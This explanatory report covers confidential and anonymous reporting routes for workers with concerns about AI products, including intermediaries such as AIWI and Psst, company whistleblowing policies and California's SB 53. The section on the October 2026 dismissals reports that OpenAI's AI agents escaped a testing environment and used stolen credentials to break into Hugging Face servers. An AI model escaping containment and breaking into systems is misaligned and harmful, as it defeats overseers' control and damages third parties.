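# Confidential Reporting Channels for Technology Workers with Concerns About AI Products

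## What choices lie between silence and going public?

Confidential reporting channels let workers raise concerns about an employer without being named publicly. Some channels belong to employers, while others are run by intermediaries, which are outside organisations that receive a worker's concern, or help shape it, before it reaches a regulator, a journalist or the public. Several nonprofits now do this for technology workers, and a few focus on people at the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Depending on the service, a worker can get a lawyer, an outside expert's opinion, or an encrypted place to leave a report until a colleague reports something similar.

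Nora, a hypothetical worker, runs safety tests at an AI company. In one test, she found that a new chatbot began to give dangerous advice about medicines in long conversations. The company released the chatbot with a public safety report that describes a dozen other tests but omits this one. Nora does not know why. A colleague may have rerun the test and found a fault in it, a manager may have thought the result too minor to include, or someone may have deliberately hidden it.

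A worker with a concern about an AI product can keep quiet, tell her manager, or use an internal channel. An internal channel is a reporting route that the employer set up, including a hotline that a contractor runs for it. Outside the company, she can go to a lawyer, a nonprofit intermediary, a regulator or a journalist, or publish a statement under her own name.

| Route | Who learns her name | Who learns the content | Who controls the next step |
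|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | The manager, and anyone the manager tells | The same people | The employer |
| Internal channel | The people who handle reports, unless she withholds her name | Those people, then investigators and executives | The employer |
| Lawyer | The lawyer | The lawyer | Nora |
| Nonprofit intermediary | Nobody, or a few staff, depending on the service | Anything from a general question to the full report | Mostly Nora, within the service's rules |
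| Regulator | Agency staff, unless she withholds her name | Agency staff, and the company in part if they investigate | The agency |
| Journalist | The reporter and perhaps an editor, unless she withholds her name | The newsroom, then its readers | The newsroom |
| Named public statement | Everyone | Everyone | Nobody, once it is out |

A lawyer acts on the client's instructions, and legal privilege generally keeps their confidential conversations about legal advice out of evidence. Some intermediaries give the worker similar control. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that finds experts to answer AI workers' questions, promises never to act on a question without the asker's explicit consent. Psst, a nonprofit that stores encrypted reports, lets the worker either hold a report until a similar one arrives or send it to Psst's lawyers. However, privilege does not cover every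 conversation with an intermediary. AIWI's *Contact Hub*, a directory of support groups, warns that AIWI's own guidance on choosing a group is not privileged and could surface in later legal proceedings, so it advises workers to leave out the details of their concern.

Regulators and newsrooms may decide to do nothing with a tip. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets and runs one of the best-known programmes for tips, received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year, according to Beri and Baker (2026) in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. They cite an estimate that 30 to 50 employees sift these tips, so a worker who writes to an agency this busy cannot count on an answer.

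### Whistleblowing, confidentiality and anonymity

Researchers usually define whistleblowing broadly, as a current or former member of an organisation reporting illegal, immoral or otherwise illegitimate conduct there to someone who can act on it. Ifeoma Ozoma, who blew the whistle herself and then created *The Tech Worker Handbook*, a collection of guides by several expert groups, defines it more simply as speaking up to improve a situation for others. Under either definition, Nora could become a whistleblower by talking to her manager. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* calls it internal reporting when a worker tells someone inside the organisation and external whistleblowing when the worker goes to the press or a government agency. Amber Scorah, a co-founder of Psst, told the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), in *Whisper Networking* (2025), that many workers make mistakes because they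 realise much too late that they are whistleblowers.

Whistleblowers tend to report inside their organisation before going outside it. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. Half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation, while at least 83% of the final ones went outside. The sample leans towards famous cases and contains only people whose reports had some effect, so it cannot show how many concerns managers settled early and quietly. A review that AIWI published in April 2026 found that six named insiders at AI and large technology companies, including Frances Haugen of Facebook, also tried internal channels before going outside. AIWI also counted 16 cases in about a year in which insiders raised AI safety concerns through journalists without giving their names to the public.

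AIWI calls those 16 disclosures anonymous, although a reporter may well have known who was speaking. The recipient of a confidential report knows who made it and undertakes not to reveal the name, while the recipient of an anonymous report does not know who made it. Thomas Tamm, a US government lawyer who told The New York Times about secret surveillance, was a confidential source, because the reporters knew who he was and did not reveal his name. The person who leaked the Panama Papers, the files of an offshore law firm, was an anonymous source who withheld their name even from the journalists who received the files. Beri and Baker count both cases as anonymous, as most everyday usage does.

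Confidential and anonymous reporting carry different risks. A confidential reporter relies on the recipient to keep their identity secret, but the recipient can contact them with questions. Transparency International Estonia's *Confidential vs. anonymous reporting* notes that investigators usually cannot return to an anonymous reporter to clarify a point or give feedback. Newer tools reduce this problem. AIWI, for example, exchanges messages with people whose names it does not have. Transparency International's *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?* (2017) records a further concern from some organisations: if an employer identifies and punishes an anonymous reporter, that worker may get less protection because no document ties them to the disclosure. Under either arrangement, the contents of a report can also help identify the reporter. If only four people saw Nora's test result, the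 employer can narrow the source of a report about it to those four.

### Why the middle routes matter in AI work

Nora may not be sure that what she has found is illegal or that any agency exists to pursue it, as an accountant who finds forged invoices would be. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) describe a hypothetical company much like hers. A routine internal test shows that its new model can carry out devastating cyberattacks with a little coaxing. Under pressure to compete, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to evade and misstates the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold conclude that it is highly uncertain whether this conduct is illegal, and that an employee who reported it confidentially to a government agency might have no recourse if the company fired them. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer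 and colleagues (2025) write that even a smaller lapse, releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy, may break no law.

California has since passed SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models. Its threshold for safety disclosures is a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Bad advice about medicines might never clearly meet that threshold. Workers can also make the opposite mistake and assume that no law can help them. According to AIWI's directory, a large gap between a company's public statements and its internal reality may interest the SEC, in which case a regulator could look into Nora's omitted test after all. Before she picks a recipient, she needs somebody to tell her which of these situations she is in.

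Her evidence is also incomplete. She saw the test and the published report, but she did not attend the meeting where the decision connecting them was made. Jones (2025) reports in *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* that companies increasingly divide information so that one person sees less of the whole. Jennifer Gibson, a whistleblower lawyer and another co-founder of Psst, gave CJR an example from Meta during the war in Gaza. Three insiders each had a piece of the story of how the company was moderating posts. Two went to different journalists and one to a civil society group, and the story never came out. Ed Pierson, who blew the whistle on Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft, told Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab that contact with other Boeing employees might have brought a fuller picture to light earlier. Gibson and Pierson, a Psst board member, both have a stake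 in the remedy they recommend, and nobody can know whether pooling the evidence would have changed the result in either case.

Nora also needs to find out whether her worry is sound. Anyone judging her result would have to know how many conversations she ran, how realistic they were and how earlier versions of the chatbot behaved. Bullock and Arnold observe that often only the people who helped create a model have the information and expertise to identify its risks. But the colleagues who could check her reasoning work for the company she is worried about. A good employment lawyer can explain the contract she signed but may not know whether her test means anything. AIWI acknowledges that most whistleblower support groups have no AI expertise in-house. It also says it often hears from insiders who believe they can go only to a journalist or a lawyer, neither of whom is an obvious person to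 ask about the quality of a safety test.

### The first-mover problem

Nora may not be the only one who noticed the omission. The first-mover problem arises when several worried workers each wait for another to report first, so nobody reports. Gibson told TIME in January 2025 that if one technology worker is concerned about what a company is doing, others probably are too, "but nobody wants to be first."

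Suppose five testers know about the missing result. Each would report it with one other person, but none would report it alone, because a lone reporter is easy to single out and dismiss. All five therefore stay silent, since no one gains by going first, even though they would all prefer that two of them reported it. Each tester also sees four calm colleagues and may conclude that the result was harmless.

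Mark MacGann, for example, is a former Uber executive who gave The Guardian more than 100,000 company records in 2022. He had waited many months for concerned colleagues to step forward, according to *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). GIJN adds that workplace surveillance and the prospect of losing a technology salary have since made it riskier to go first.

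This problem needs a different remedy from fear of exposure. A perfectly anonymous hotline would hide Nora's name but leave her unaware of the other four. It would help if the five could find one another before any of them committed to anything, and some intermediaries try to make that possible. This would not help a worker who is the only witness.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In May 2024 reporters revealed that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to agree never to criticise the company or lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, had refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. On 4 June Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former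 employees of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI.

The signatories argued that insiders were among the few people able to hold AI companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking to anyone except the company. They also said that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal acts, but many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked the companies for four commitments: to neither make nor enforce agreements against risk-related criticism, to provide a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns, to support open criticism with an exception for trade secrets, and not to retaliate against people who made confidential information public after other processes had failed.

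*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* proposes an anonymous process for raising concerns with a company's board, regulators, and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. William Saunders, one of the signatories, explains in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that all the recipients should get the concern at the same time, so that somebody without a conflict of interest can assess it. His example of a bad system is a phone line to a single board member who can tell who is calling and can keep an embarrassing matter quiet. The independent organisation would stand in where no regulator exists or where the regulator lacks the expertise. It should have no incentive to play problems down and should be obliged to protect the confidential information it receives. Ideally, it would also have enough standing to announce, without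 giving the details, that it has received several concerns on a subject and thinks the company is behaving irresponsibly.

In return, the signatories accepted that once an adequate process existed, workers should use it before going public. Until then, they wanted workers to stay free to speak publicly. Saunders describes a hypothetical company that promises a response within 30 days. An employee reports a concern, hears nothing in that time, and only then talks to a reporter, sharing as little confidential information as possible.

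Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, found the letter disappointing because it focused on legal protection and covered too little about the harms of AI. That description is fair, but the signatories' complaint was that they could not safely discuss what they knew. The wording of the second request raises a harder problem. The process was meant to be anonymous but limited to current and former employees, and the letter does not explain how somebody could confirm that a reporter belongs to that group without learning who the reporter is.

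Support for technology whistleblowers is older than the letter. According to The Signals Network's *Empowering Tech Workers*, the nonprofit began in 2017 and its technology project, a partnership with Amnesty International, began in 2021. Services closer to Nora's position appeared after June 2024. Third Opinion, now an AIWI service, began taking anonymous questions from AI workers later that year, and AIWI thanks Saunders, among others, for his support. Gibson, Scorah and Rebecca Petras founded Psst in September 2024 and opened its encrypted "safe" in January 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published whistleblower policies, as The Information reported. None of these is quite the expert body that the signatories had in mind. Third Opinion asks workers to leave confidential information out of their questions, and Psst offers lawyers and a chance of finding a colleague, but no panel of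 experts to judge whether a company is acting responsibly.

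## Why might a worker avoid the company's own reporting line?

An internal channel can bring a concern to people who are allowed to see the confidential details and have the power to fix the problem. But the employer controls what happens to the report, even if a contractor runs the hotline. A worker who doubts her company's honesty may not want to rely on it to investigate itself, or to give it a reason to find out who complained.

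### How a company handles a report

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, dated 12 January 2026, has different processes for reports of misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking a law, a regulation or a company policy, or creating a health and safety risk at work. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. Staff check for conflicts of interest, then pass the report to an investigator, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations or a security team. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to establish whether anyone broke a law or policy. The investigator then discusses the findings with HR and agrees on the outcome with the appropriate manager. Barring extenuating circumstances, the reporter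 gets an update within 30 days. In some cases, including those involving harassment or retaliation, staff may contact the reporter again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask whether anyone has punished them for speaking up.

OpenAI reviews AI safety concerns but says these reviews are not formal investigations. The Compliance team and subject experts ask whether the right decision-makers had enough information. They may conclude that the company made a business or policy decision with the appropriate people involved, and close the review. They may also take the concern to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Compliance tells the reporter when the review ends, but the two-day and 30-day targets appear only in the steps for misconduct.

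If Nora's employer used this policy, she could not predict how her report would be handled, because that would depend largely on how Compliance classified it. If someone deliberately broke a company rule by leaving out her test, that would be misconduct, and an investigator would interview the people involved. If managers honestly thought the result was too minor to publish, her report would be a safety concern, and the review could end with a finding that the right people had made the decision.

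Many companies hire a contractor to run the hotline. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports that Anthropic uses NAVEX, which sells reporting software. A worker can open the reporting page on her own computer and gets a random password, which lets her log in later to answer the company's questions without revealing her name. OpenAI, which opened its Integrity Line in April 2024, says it cannot access an anonymous report's metadata, such as the time and the network used, to identify the reporter.

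A contractor that runs a reporting line can hide technical clues to a worker's identity, but it still delivers the report to the employer. Its software does not remove clues in the report itself, such as a test result that only four people saw. OpenAI's Compliance team manages the company's Integrity Line. At Anthropic, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the company's main safety policy, or to the president if they concern that officer.

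### What the companies' policies cover

OpenAI and Anthropic have published whistleblowing policies, although Anthropic's covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing severe risks from its models. For other companies, most of the public detail comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The table below uses the two published policies, Google DeepMind's and xAI's answers in the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), and the account of Meta's code of conduct in the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Neither the institute nor AIWI rated Microsoft.

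| Company | Who may report | Which concerns count | Anonymous reports | Who handles them | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Employees, interns, contractors and others providing services; more people in the EU | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Yes | Compliance, with other teams or experts | Banned, with discipline up to dismissal |
| Anthropic | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president | Anthropic regards these reports as legally protected |
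| Google DeepMind | Current and former employees, contractors, research partners and suppliers | Legal breaches, safety concerns and misleading statements | Yes | Staff who can investigate senior managers without approval | Banned, with a procedure for complaints |
| Meta | Employees | Concerns under its code of conduct | It has an integrity line, but its whistleblower policy is not public | Described in its code of conduct | Banned in its code of conduct |
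| xAI | Employees | Legal breaches | Yes, with no technical safeguards specified | Compliance or legal department | No specific forms of retaliation listed |

The answers from Google DeepMind and xAI date from November 2025 and describe documents that outsiders cannot check. The institute also asked whether each policy explicitly covered misleading statements to outsiders, or differences between a company's public claims and its internal practices, which is the closest match to Nora's concern. Anthropic and Google DeepMind said yes, while OpenAI and xAI did not select that option. OpenAI has since rewritten its policy, but its examples still do not include misleading the public about a safety test. The examples are not exhaustive, so Nora could report her concern anyway.

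At Anthropic, Nora would first have to work out whether the omission breached the Responsible Scaling Policy. Other violations fall under policies that Anthropic had not published by December 2025. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also describes an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for safety suggestions. She could raise a problem with medical advice in that forum, but the document describes only the channel for Responsible Scaling Policy breaches as anonymous.

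The companies also differ on whether a worker can take the same concern outside. When the institute asked OpenAI about external disclosures, giving regulators, journalists and civil-society groups as examples, the company said it broadly protected such disclosures but added that its policy specifically protected reports to agencies that enforce laws. The policy's 2026 version also names Congress and other authorities, but not journalists or nonprofits, though an appendix for EU staff notes that the law protects public disclosure in limited circumstances. The policy also lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct, so a worker who sends internal documents to an intermediary could herself be investigated.

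Overall scores don't show most of these differences. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google 4.9, OpenAI 4.8 and Anthropic 4.7, compared with 2.2 for Meta and 1.0 for xAI. OpenAI got 10 for making its policy easy to find and 3 for the range of people it protected, while Google got 2 for ease of finding and 10 for range. These scores predate Anthropic's publication and OpenAI's rewrite.

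### The campaign to publish the policies

In July 2025, AIWI launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies at an event on Capitol Hill, with support from more than 30 organisations and experts, including Psst, The Signals Network and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The campaign's open call, *AI Companies*, asks companies to publish their full policies first, then evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and the proportion of whistleblowers who later left the company. AIWI argues that none of this would reveal trade secrets, and cites a 2024 study which found that 54% of 70 Dutch companies published statistics about whistleblowing cases.

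One AI company responded with a cease-and-desist letter. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, said in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that AIWI had offered the company help before and after the launch. He declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it, so the public has not heard its side.

Anthropic published its partial policy in December 2025, and OpenAI's expanded version followed in January. It is hard to know how much the campaign influenced either. Koch said Anthropic had acted without direct pressure from regulators or a public scandal. AIWI had sent a critique of OpenAI's three-page 2024 policy to the company's leaders, who replied that they were already revising it. California had also passed SB 53 in September 2025, and OpenAI refers to that law in its new policy.

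AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI's new policy at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. AIWI welcomed the central role for Compliance, because the old policy had relied heavily on company lawyers, whose duty is to protect the company. But it found no way to appeal an outcome and no clear account of how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and executives. OpenAI promises only EU staff, in an appendix, that it won't reveal a reporter's identity without consent unless the law requires it. AIWI also noted that OpenAI had not committed to publishing any results.

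AIWI's assessment is more detailed than the institute's scores, but its reviewers have a stake in the outcome. AIWI advises workers who are unsure about reporting internally, and Jennifer Gibson of Psst, which runs an alternative to internal channels, helped review the 2024 policy. Readers can still easily check their specific criticisms against OpenAI's text. AIWI also credited Anthropic with committing to monitor and review compliance with its policy, which AIWI called a first among frontier AI companies. In January 2026, AIWI still listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as not having published their policies.

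### What California requires

SB 53 requires large frontier developers, the biggest companies that train the most advanced AI models, to provide an anonymous internal reporting process. It gives the right to use that process to "covered employees", whose work involves addressing critical safety risks. Nora might qualify because she runs safety tests, but a salesperson who heard about her result probably would not. Even if Nora qualifies, her concern about medical advice could fail to meet the law's high threshold for harm.

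According to AIWI, the company must update the person who made the report every month during an investigation. It must also tell its officers and directors about whistleblowing activity every quarter, use a separate process when a report accuses senior leaders, and give employees a notice of their rights each year. The law also bans retaliation against covered employees. The quarterly reports could help if a middle manager would otherwise keep a concern quiet. However, they go to people who run the company, so they may do little to reassure a worker who distrusts its leaders.

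OpenAI appears to go further than SB 53 in one respect, because it does not limit its anonymous line to covered employees. But AIWI found no commitment in OpenAI's policy to monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors, annual notices or a separate process for complaints about senior leaders. Although OpenAI may do all of these things anyway, an employee who read only the policy would not know to expect them.

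### How risky is internal reporting?

Whistleblower advocates often warn that internal reports lead to retaliation. AIWI cites a figure that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had first reported internally. The National Whistleblower Center, a nonprofit led by the whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially if company lawyers handle the reports. Those lawyers are not obliged to pass a complaint to the government.

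The 95% figure does not measure Nora's risk of retaliation, because it excludes people who reported internally and suffered none. About three-quarters of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards in the agency's 2021 report had first tried to raise their concerns internally. If most whistleblowers report internally first, most retaliation cases will involve people who did so, even if reporting internally carries no extra risk. Employers also cannot retaliate for an SEC report they never learn about.

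The US Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act's protections against retaliation do not cover a worker who reports only internally and not to the SEC. AIWI adds that company policies usually do not give employees enforceable rights, because most US technology workers have contracts that let the employer dismiss them at will. A company's promise not to retaliate may therefore offer less protection than it appears to.

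Workers may also fear consequences that are hard to prove. OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes isolating someone or singling them out because they raised a concern, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A reporter who gets a bad review a few months later could struggle to show that it was retaliation. One insider told AIWI in an anonymous survey that they expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination." Another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. A former insider said that managers automatically learned when someone took training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI quotes these people without giving numbers, so it is unclear how many colleagues share their views.

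### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI has given its staff a more concrete reason to worry. In July 2026 the company revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published its report in late August.

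About a month later OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation of the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. OpenAI had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety group, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

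*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes the joint letter and social media posts in which the three gave their side. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not complete her request to remove it. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The three also denied leaking to The Information concerns about monitoring OpenAI's latest Astra model.

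OpenAI rejected this account. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, but it did not give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

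This dispute illustrates a risk for workers like Nora, although outsiders cannot settle it from what the two sides have published. OpenAI's policy protects someone who raises a concern in good faith but treats unauthorised disclosure and improper system access as misconduct. An employer can therefore say it dismissed a worker for how she handled information, and she may struggle to show that her concern was the real reason. The three former employees wrote that their dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak. If so, the dismissals could discourage internal reports whichever account is correct. The dispute is poor evidence of how OpenAI treats people who use the Integrity Line, however, because the published accusations concern shared information and access to email.

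### The case for reporting internally first

Despite these risks, Nora might get the best answer from inside the company. A colleague who reran her test and found a fault could show her the new result, which an outside expert might never learn about. OpenAI prefers to start with ordinary discussion because, it argues, staff often need a lot of context to evaluate safety concerns. An internal report also lets Nora describe the test fully without sending confidential information outside the company. In the EU, a company's failure to act on an internal report is also one of the limited circumstances in which the law may protect a worker who then goes public.

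Some AI researchers have unusual influence over their employers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes how scarce, highly paid researchers have openly challenged executives at leading AI companies. Researchers and other employees said they had helped push OpenAI to work more closely with lawmakers in several states. OpenAI replied that internal debate was healthy, but that its policy positions depended mainly on what it saw in its own technology. Nora may have less influence than a famous researcher, so managers might not treat her the same way.

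Some evidence suggests that companies also benefit when workers use their hotlines. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms. As AIWI notes in its open call, they found that firms with more reports tended to have fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and to pay smaller amounts. A large number of reports may therefore be a sign that staff trust the system rather than that the company is badly run. But this is a correlation, and the hotlines themselves might not prevent lawsuits. Well-managed firms may both encourage reports and break fewer rules. The study also measures benefits to the firm, not to the worker, who can lose her job even if her warning helps the firm avoid a fine.

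Similarly, in a survey by EQS, which sells reporting systems, a third of the companies that had lost money through misconduct said their whistleblowing channels had uncovered more than 80% of the damage. However, financial losses are easier to count than the harm from a chatbot's bad advice, and an accountant can often confirm a false invoice more easily than a safety team can settle an argument about a test.

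Workers still seem wary of giving their names. NAVEX examined more than two million reports from over 4,000 organisations. Keating (2026), of the law firm Littler, writes in *Increased Anonymous Reporting is a Signal Compliance Leaders Cannot Ignore* that recent data show anonymous reporting rising or staying high, reversing an earlier move towards named reports. Keating thinks fear of retaliation is the likely reason. But an anonymous reporter may leave out details that could identify her, and OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague.

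Reporting internally first also makes it harder for Nora to stay anonymous if she later goes outside the company. If she raises the missing test with her manager and a journalist or regulator asks about it a month later, she will be an obvious suspect, however carefully she hid her name from them.

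## What help can a worker get before disclosing anything?

Before Nora reports the missing test, she could ask an outside expert whether it matters, but contacting one directly could get her into trouble. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety staff OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, says the explanation he heard was that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), cites his account. OpenAI gives a different reason for the dismissals. Koch and Scorah have an interest in the dispute, since they helped found AIWI and Psst, which offer workers a less direct way to get advice.

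AIWI lets workers ask an expert a question anonymously. Other nonprofits provide a lawyer, and some also pay a whistleblower's costs. A worker can use either kind of help and then decide not to report anything.

### How Third Opinion works

Third Opinion is AIWI's free service for people who work on the most advanced AI models and have seen something worrying but cannot tell how serious it is. AIWI's *Third Opinion*, a guide from August 2025, describes the process:

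1. The worker writes a question that contains no confidential information and no clues to her identity or employer.
2. She submits it through an online form, which she can open only with Tor, a system that hides the network she is using. She gets a code to log back in and has to check for replies every day or two, because AIWI keeps no address to which it could send a notification.
3. AIWI's staff arrange an anonymous call, with no cameras or real names, to refine the question and discuss who should answer it.
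4. The staff approach experts, who see the question only after agreeing to keep it confidential.
5. AIWI passes on the experts' answers and relays any follow-up questions.
6. The worker ends the process or asks AIWI to connect her with a support organisation. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

AIWI usually recruits experts for each question. They may be academics, independent researchers, think-tank staff or lawyers. *Launching Third Opinion*, the 2024 post that announced the service, says the experts can also hold a Delphi round if there is time and everyone agrees. In a Delphi round, experts answer separately, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers.

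The experts must have no meaningful involvement with any organisation related to the worker's employer. However, AIWI asks the worker only what type of organisation she works for, so its staff might not know that an expert advises her company. She may be better placed to notice such a conflict, but AIWI does not tell her the experts' names by default. She can ask for them and can refuse to let anyone she can't identify see her question.

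The main steps had not changed by July 2026. AIWI's *Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns*, a shorter summary from that month, describes an anonymous question, jointly chosen experts and relayed answers. It does not give a deletion period or waiting time, so a worker who cares about either would need to ask AIWI whether the 2025 details still apply.

Third Opinion is meant for workers who have a question about a frontier AI model and a problem that is not yet public, and who are nervous about approaching experts directly. Someone who works on a small company's hiring software might not qualify, although AIWI invites anyone who is unsure to submit a question anyway. Lawyers and journalists who are helping an insider can also use the service.

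### Tom's question

AIWI illustrates the process with Tom, a fictional employee of Omega AI Labs. Omega runs evaluations, or "evals", of its models but does not publish the results. Tom suspects that a company of Omega's size should publish them, but he worries that he is overreacting. He also doesn't want outsiders to learn that Omega keeps them private.

Tom opens the form on his own computer and asks, "Should my lab publish their model evals?" When he logs in two days later, he finds an offer of a call. During the call, he and the staff replace his question with three others:

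- Which factors should decide whether a lab publishes evaluations of its models' capabilities?
- In which circumstances should it publish them, and in which should it not?
- What public precedents have leading labs set?

The words "my lab" in Tom's first version show that the question comes from an employee and suggest that the employer keeps its results private. That version could also lead someone who knows nothing about Omega's models to answer yes or no. The new questions could come from a student or a policy researcher. They are also more useful to Tom, because he can apply the answers to facts the experts never see. For instance, if an expert says a lab may withhold results that would help somebody build a weapon, Tom can check whether any of Omega's results would do so.

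Tom suggests two independent researchers, and AIWI knows of a third. Over the next three weeks, AIWI gathers their answers and passes them on. Tom uses the advice to persuade his team to change its policy, and AIWI deletes his question after 21 days. AIWI wrote this story to explain its service, so its outcome is not evidence of how real cases turn out.

### Can a question be both safe and useful?

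Tom's case is fairly easy, because every AI company has to decide which evaluations to publish. Nora's concern is more unusual. AIWI advises workers to consider whether a knowledgeable colleague who read the question could work out who sent it. It also wants the question to be as specific as possible, because a generic question may get a generic answer or none. Nora could struggle to write a question that is specific but doesn't identify her, as three possible versions show.

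| Nora's question | What an expert could tell her | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Should a company omit a test from its safety report if its new chatbot gave dangerous advice about medicines in long conversations? | How serious the failure is, and whether the omission misleads readers | Her employer, to anyone who knows about the result |
| When should a developer publish a test that found a problem only in long conversations? | How much testing would make such a result reliable, and when other companies have published similar ones | The kind of test, which might point to a small group of testers |
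| When should a developer publish a failed safety test? | General principles and public precedents | Very little |

The second version is probably the best compromise. Nora could make it more useful by asking how the answer would change under different conditions, an approach AIWI suggests. For example, she could ask whether the expert would worry more if the test had used 2,000 conversations instead of 20, and how a different result from a rerun would change their view. She would not have to say which of these describes her test.

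However, this method works only for conditions Nora thinks to ask about. An expert who saw the full test might notice a flaw she had not considered. Comparisons with other companies also rely on public information, so she would not learn whether rival labs quietly leave out similar results.

Another problem is that AIWI says answers can take several weeks, although it will try to go faster if necessary. Tom can probably wait that long to question a standing policy, but people are already asking Nora's chatbot about medicines. She also has to keep logging in while she waits, because AIWI deletes conversations after "inactivity." It doesn't define the term, so she can't be sure that the experts' work on her answer would count as activity.

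The experts may also use her question to inform their own research, as long as they do not reveal that it came from Third Opinion. AIWI says it could not realistically forbid this, because a suitable expert is probably already working on something similar. Nora might welcome it, since better research on long conversations could make other chatbots safer. But if an expert published a paper on the subject soon afterwards, her employer might wonder what had prompted it. This is another reason for her question not to include anything that only an insider would know.

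AIWI does not guarantee that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right. It also tells experts never to advise a worker to break a contract. An expert could tell Nora what evidence would settle the matter but should not encourage her to copy it if her contract forbids that.

### What the support organisations supply

An expert who knew the facts could give Nora a better answer. According to AIWI's *Get help with your legal fees*, a guide to free legal help and grants, a lawyer can bring in technical experts under legal privilege. Nora could then discuss her actual test instead of a disguised version. AIWI offers to introduce her lawyers to the experts who answered her anonymous question, where the law allows.

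A worker who wants a lawyer from a nonprofit first goes through intake, in which the organisation reads her request and decides whether it can help. Psst invites technology and AI workers to get in touch even if they are "not 100% sure it's a big deal" or have only one small piece of the story. According to AIWI's *Psst.org*, if Psst cannot take a case, it tries to refer the worker to someone who can, such as an employment lawyer where she lives.

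The Signals Network's *How we support whistleblowers* says that the group does not represent anyone until both sides have signed a retainer, the agreement that makes someone a lawyer's client. Whistleblower Aid and the Government Accountability Project, two other nonprofits that represent whistleblowers, have the same rule. Nora should not assume she has a lawyer just because one has replied to her.

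Workers may need money as much as advice. AIWI estimates that legal fees in a retaliation case commonly run from $20,000 to $200,000, and that whistleblowers earn an average of 7% to 10% less a year. Some organisations therefore give grants for lawyers, court costs, rent, relocation or therapy. The Signals Network also works with specialists who improve workers' digital and physical security, and it helps people find their next job.

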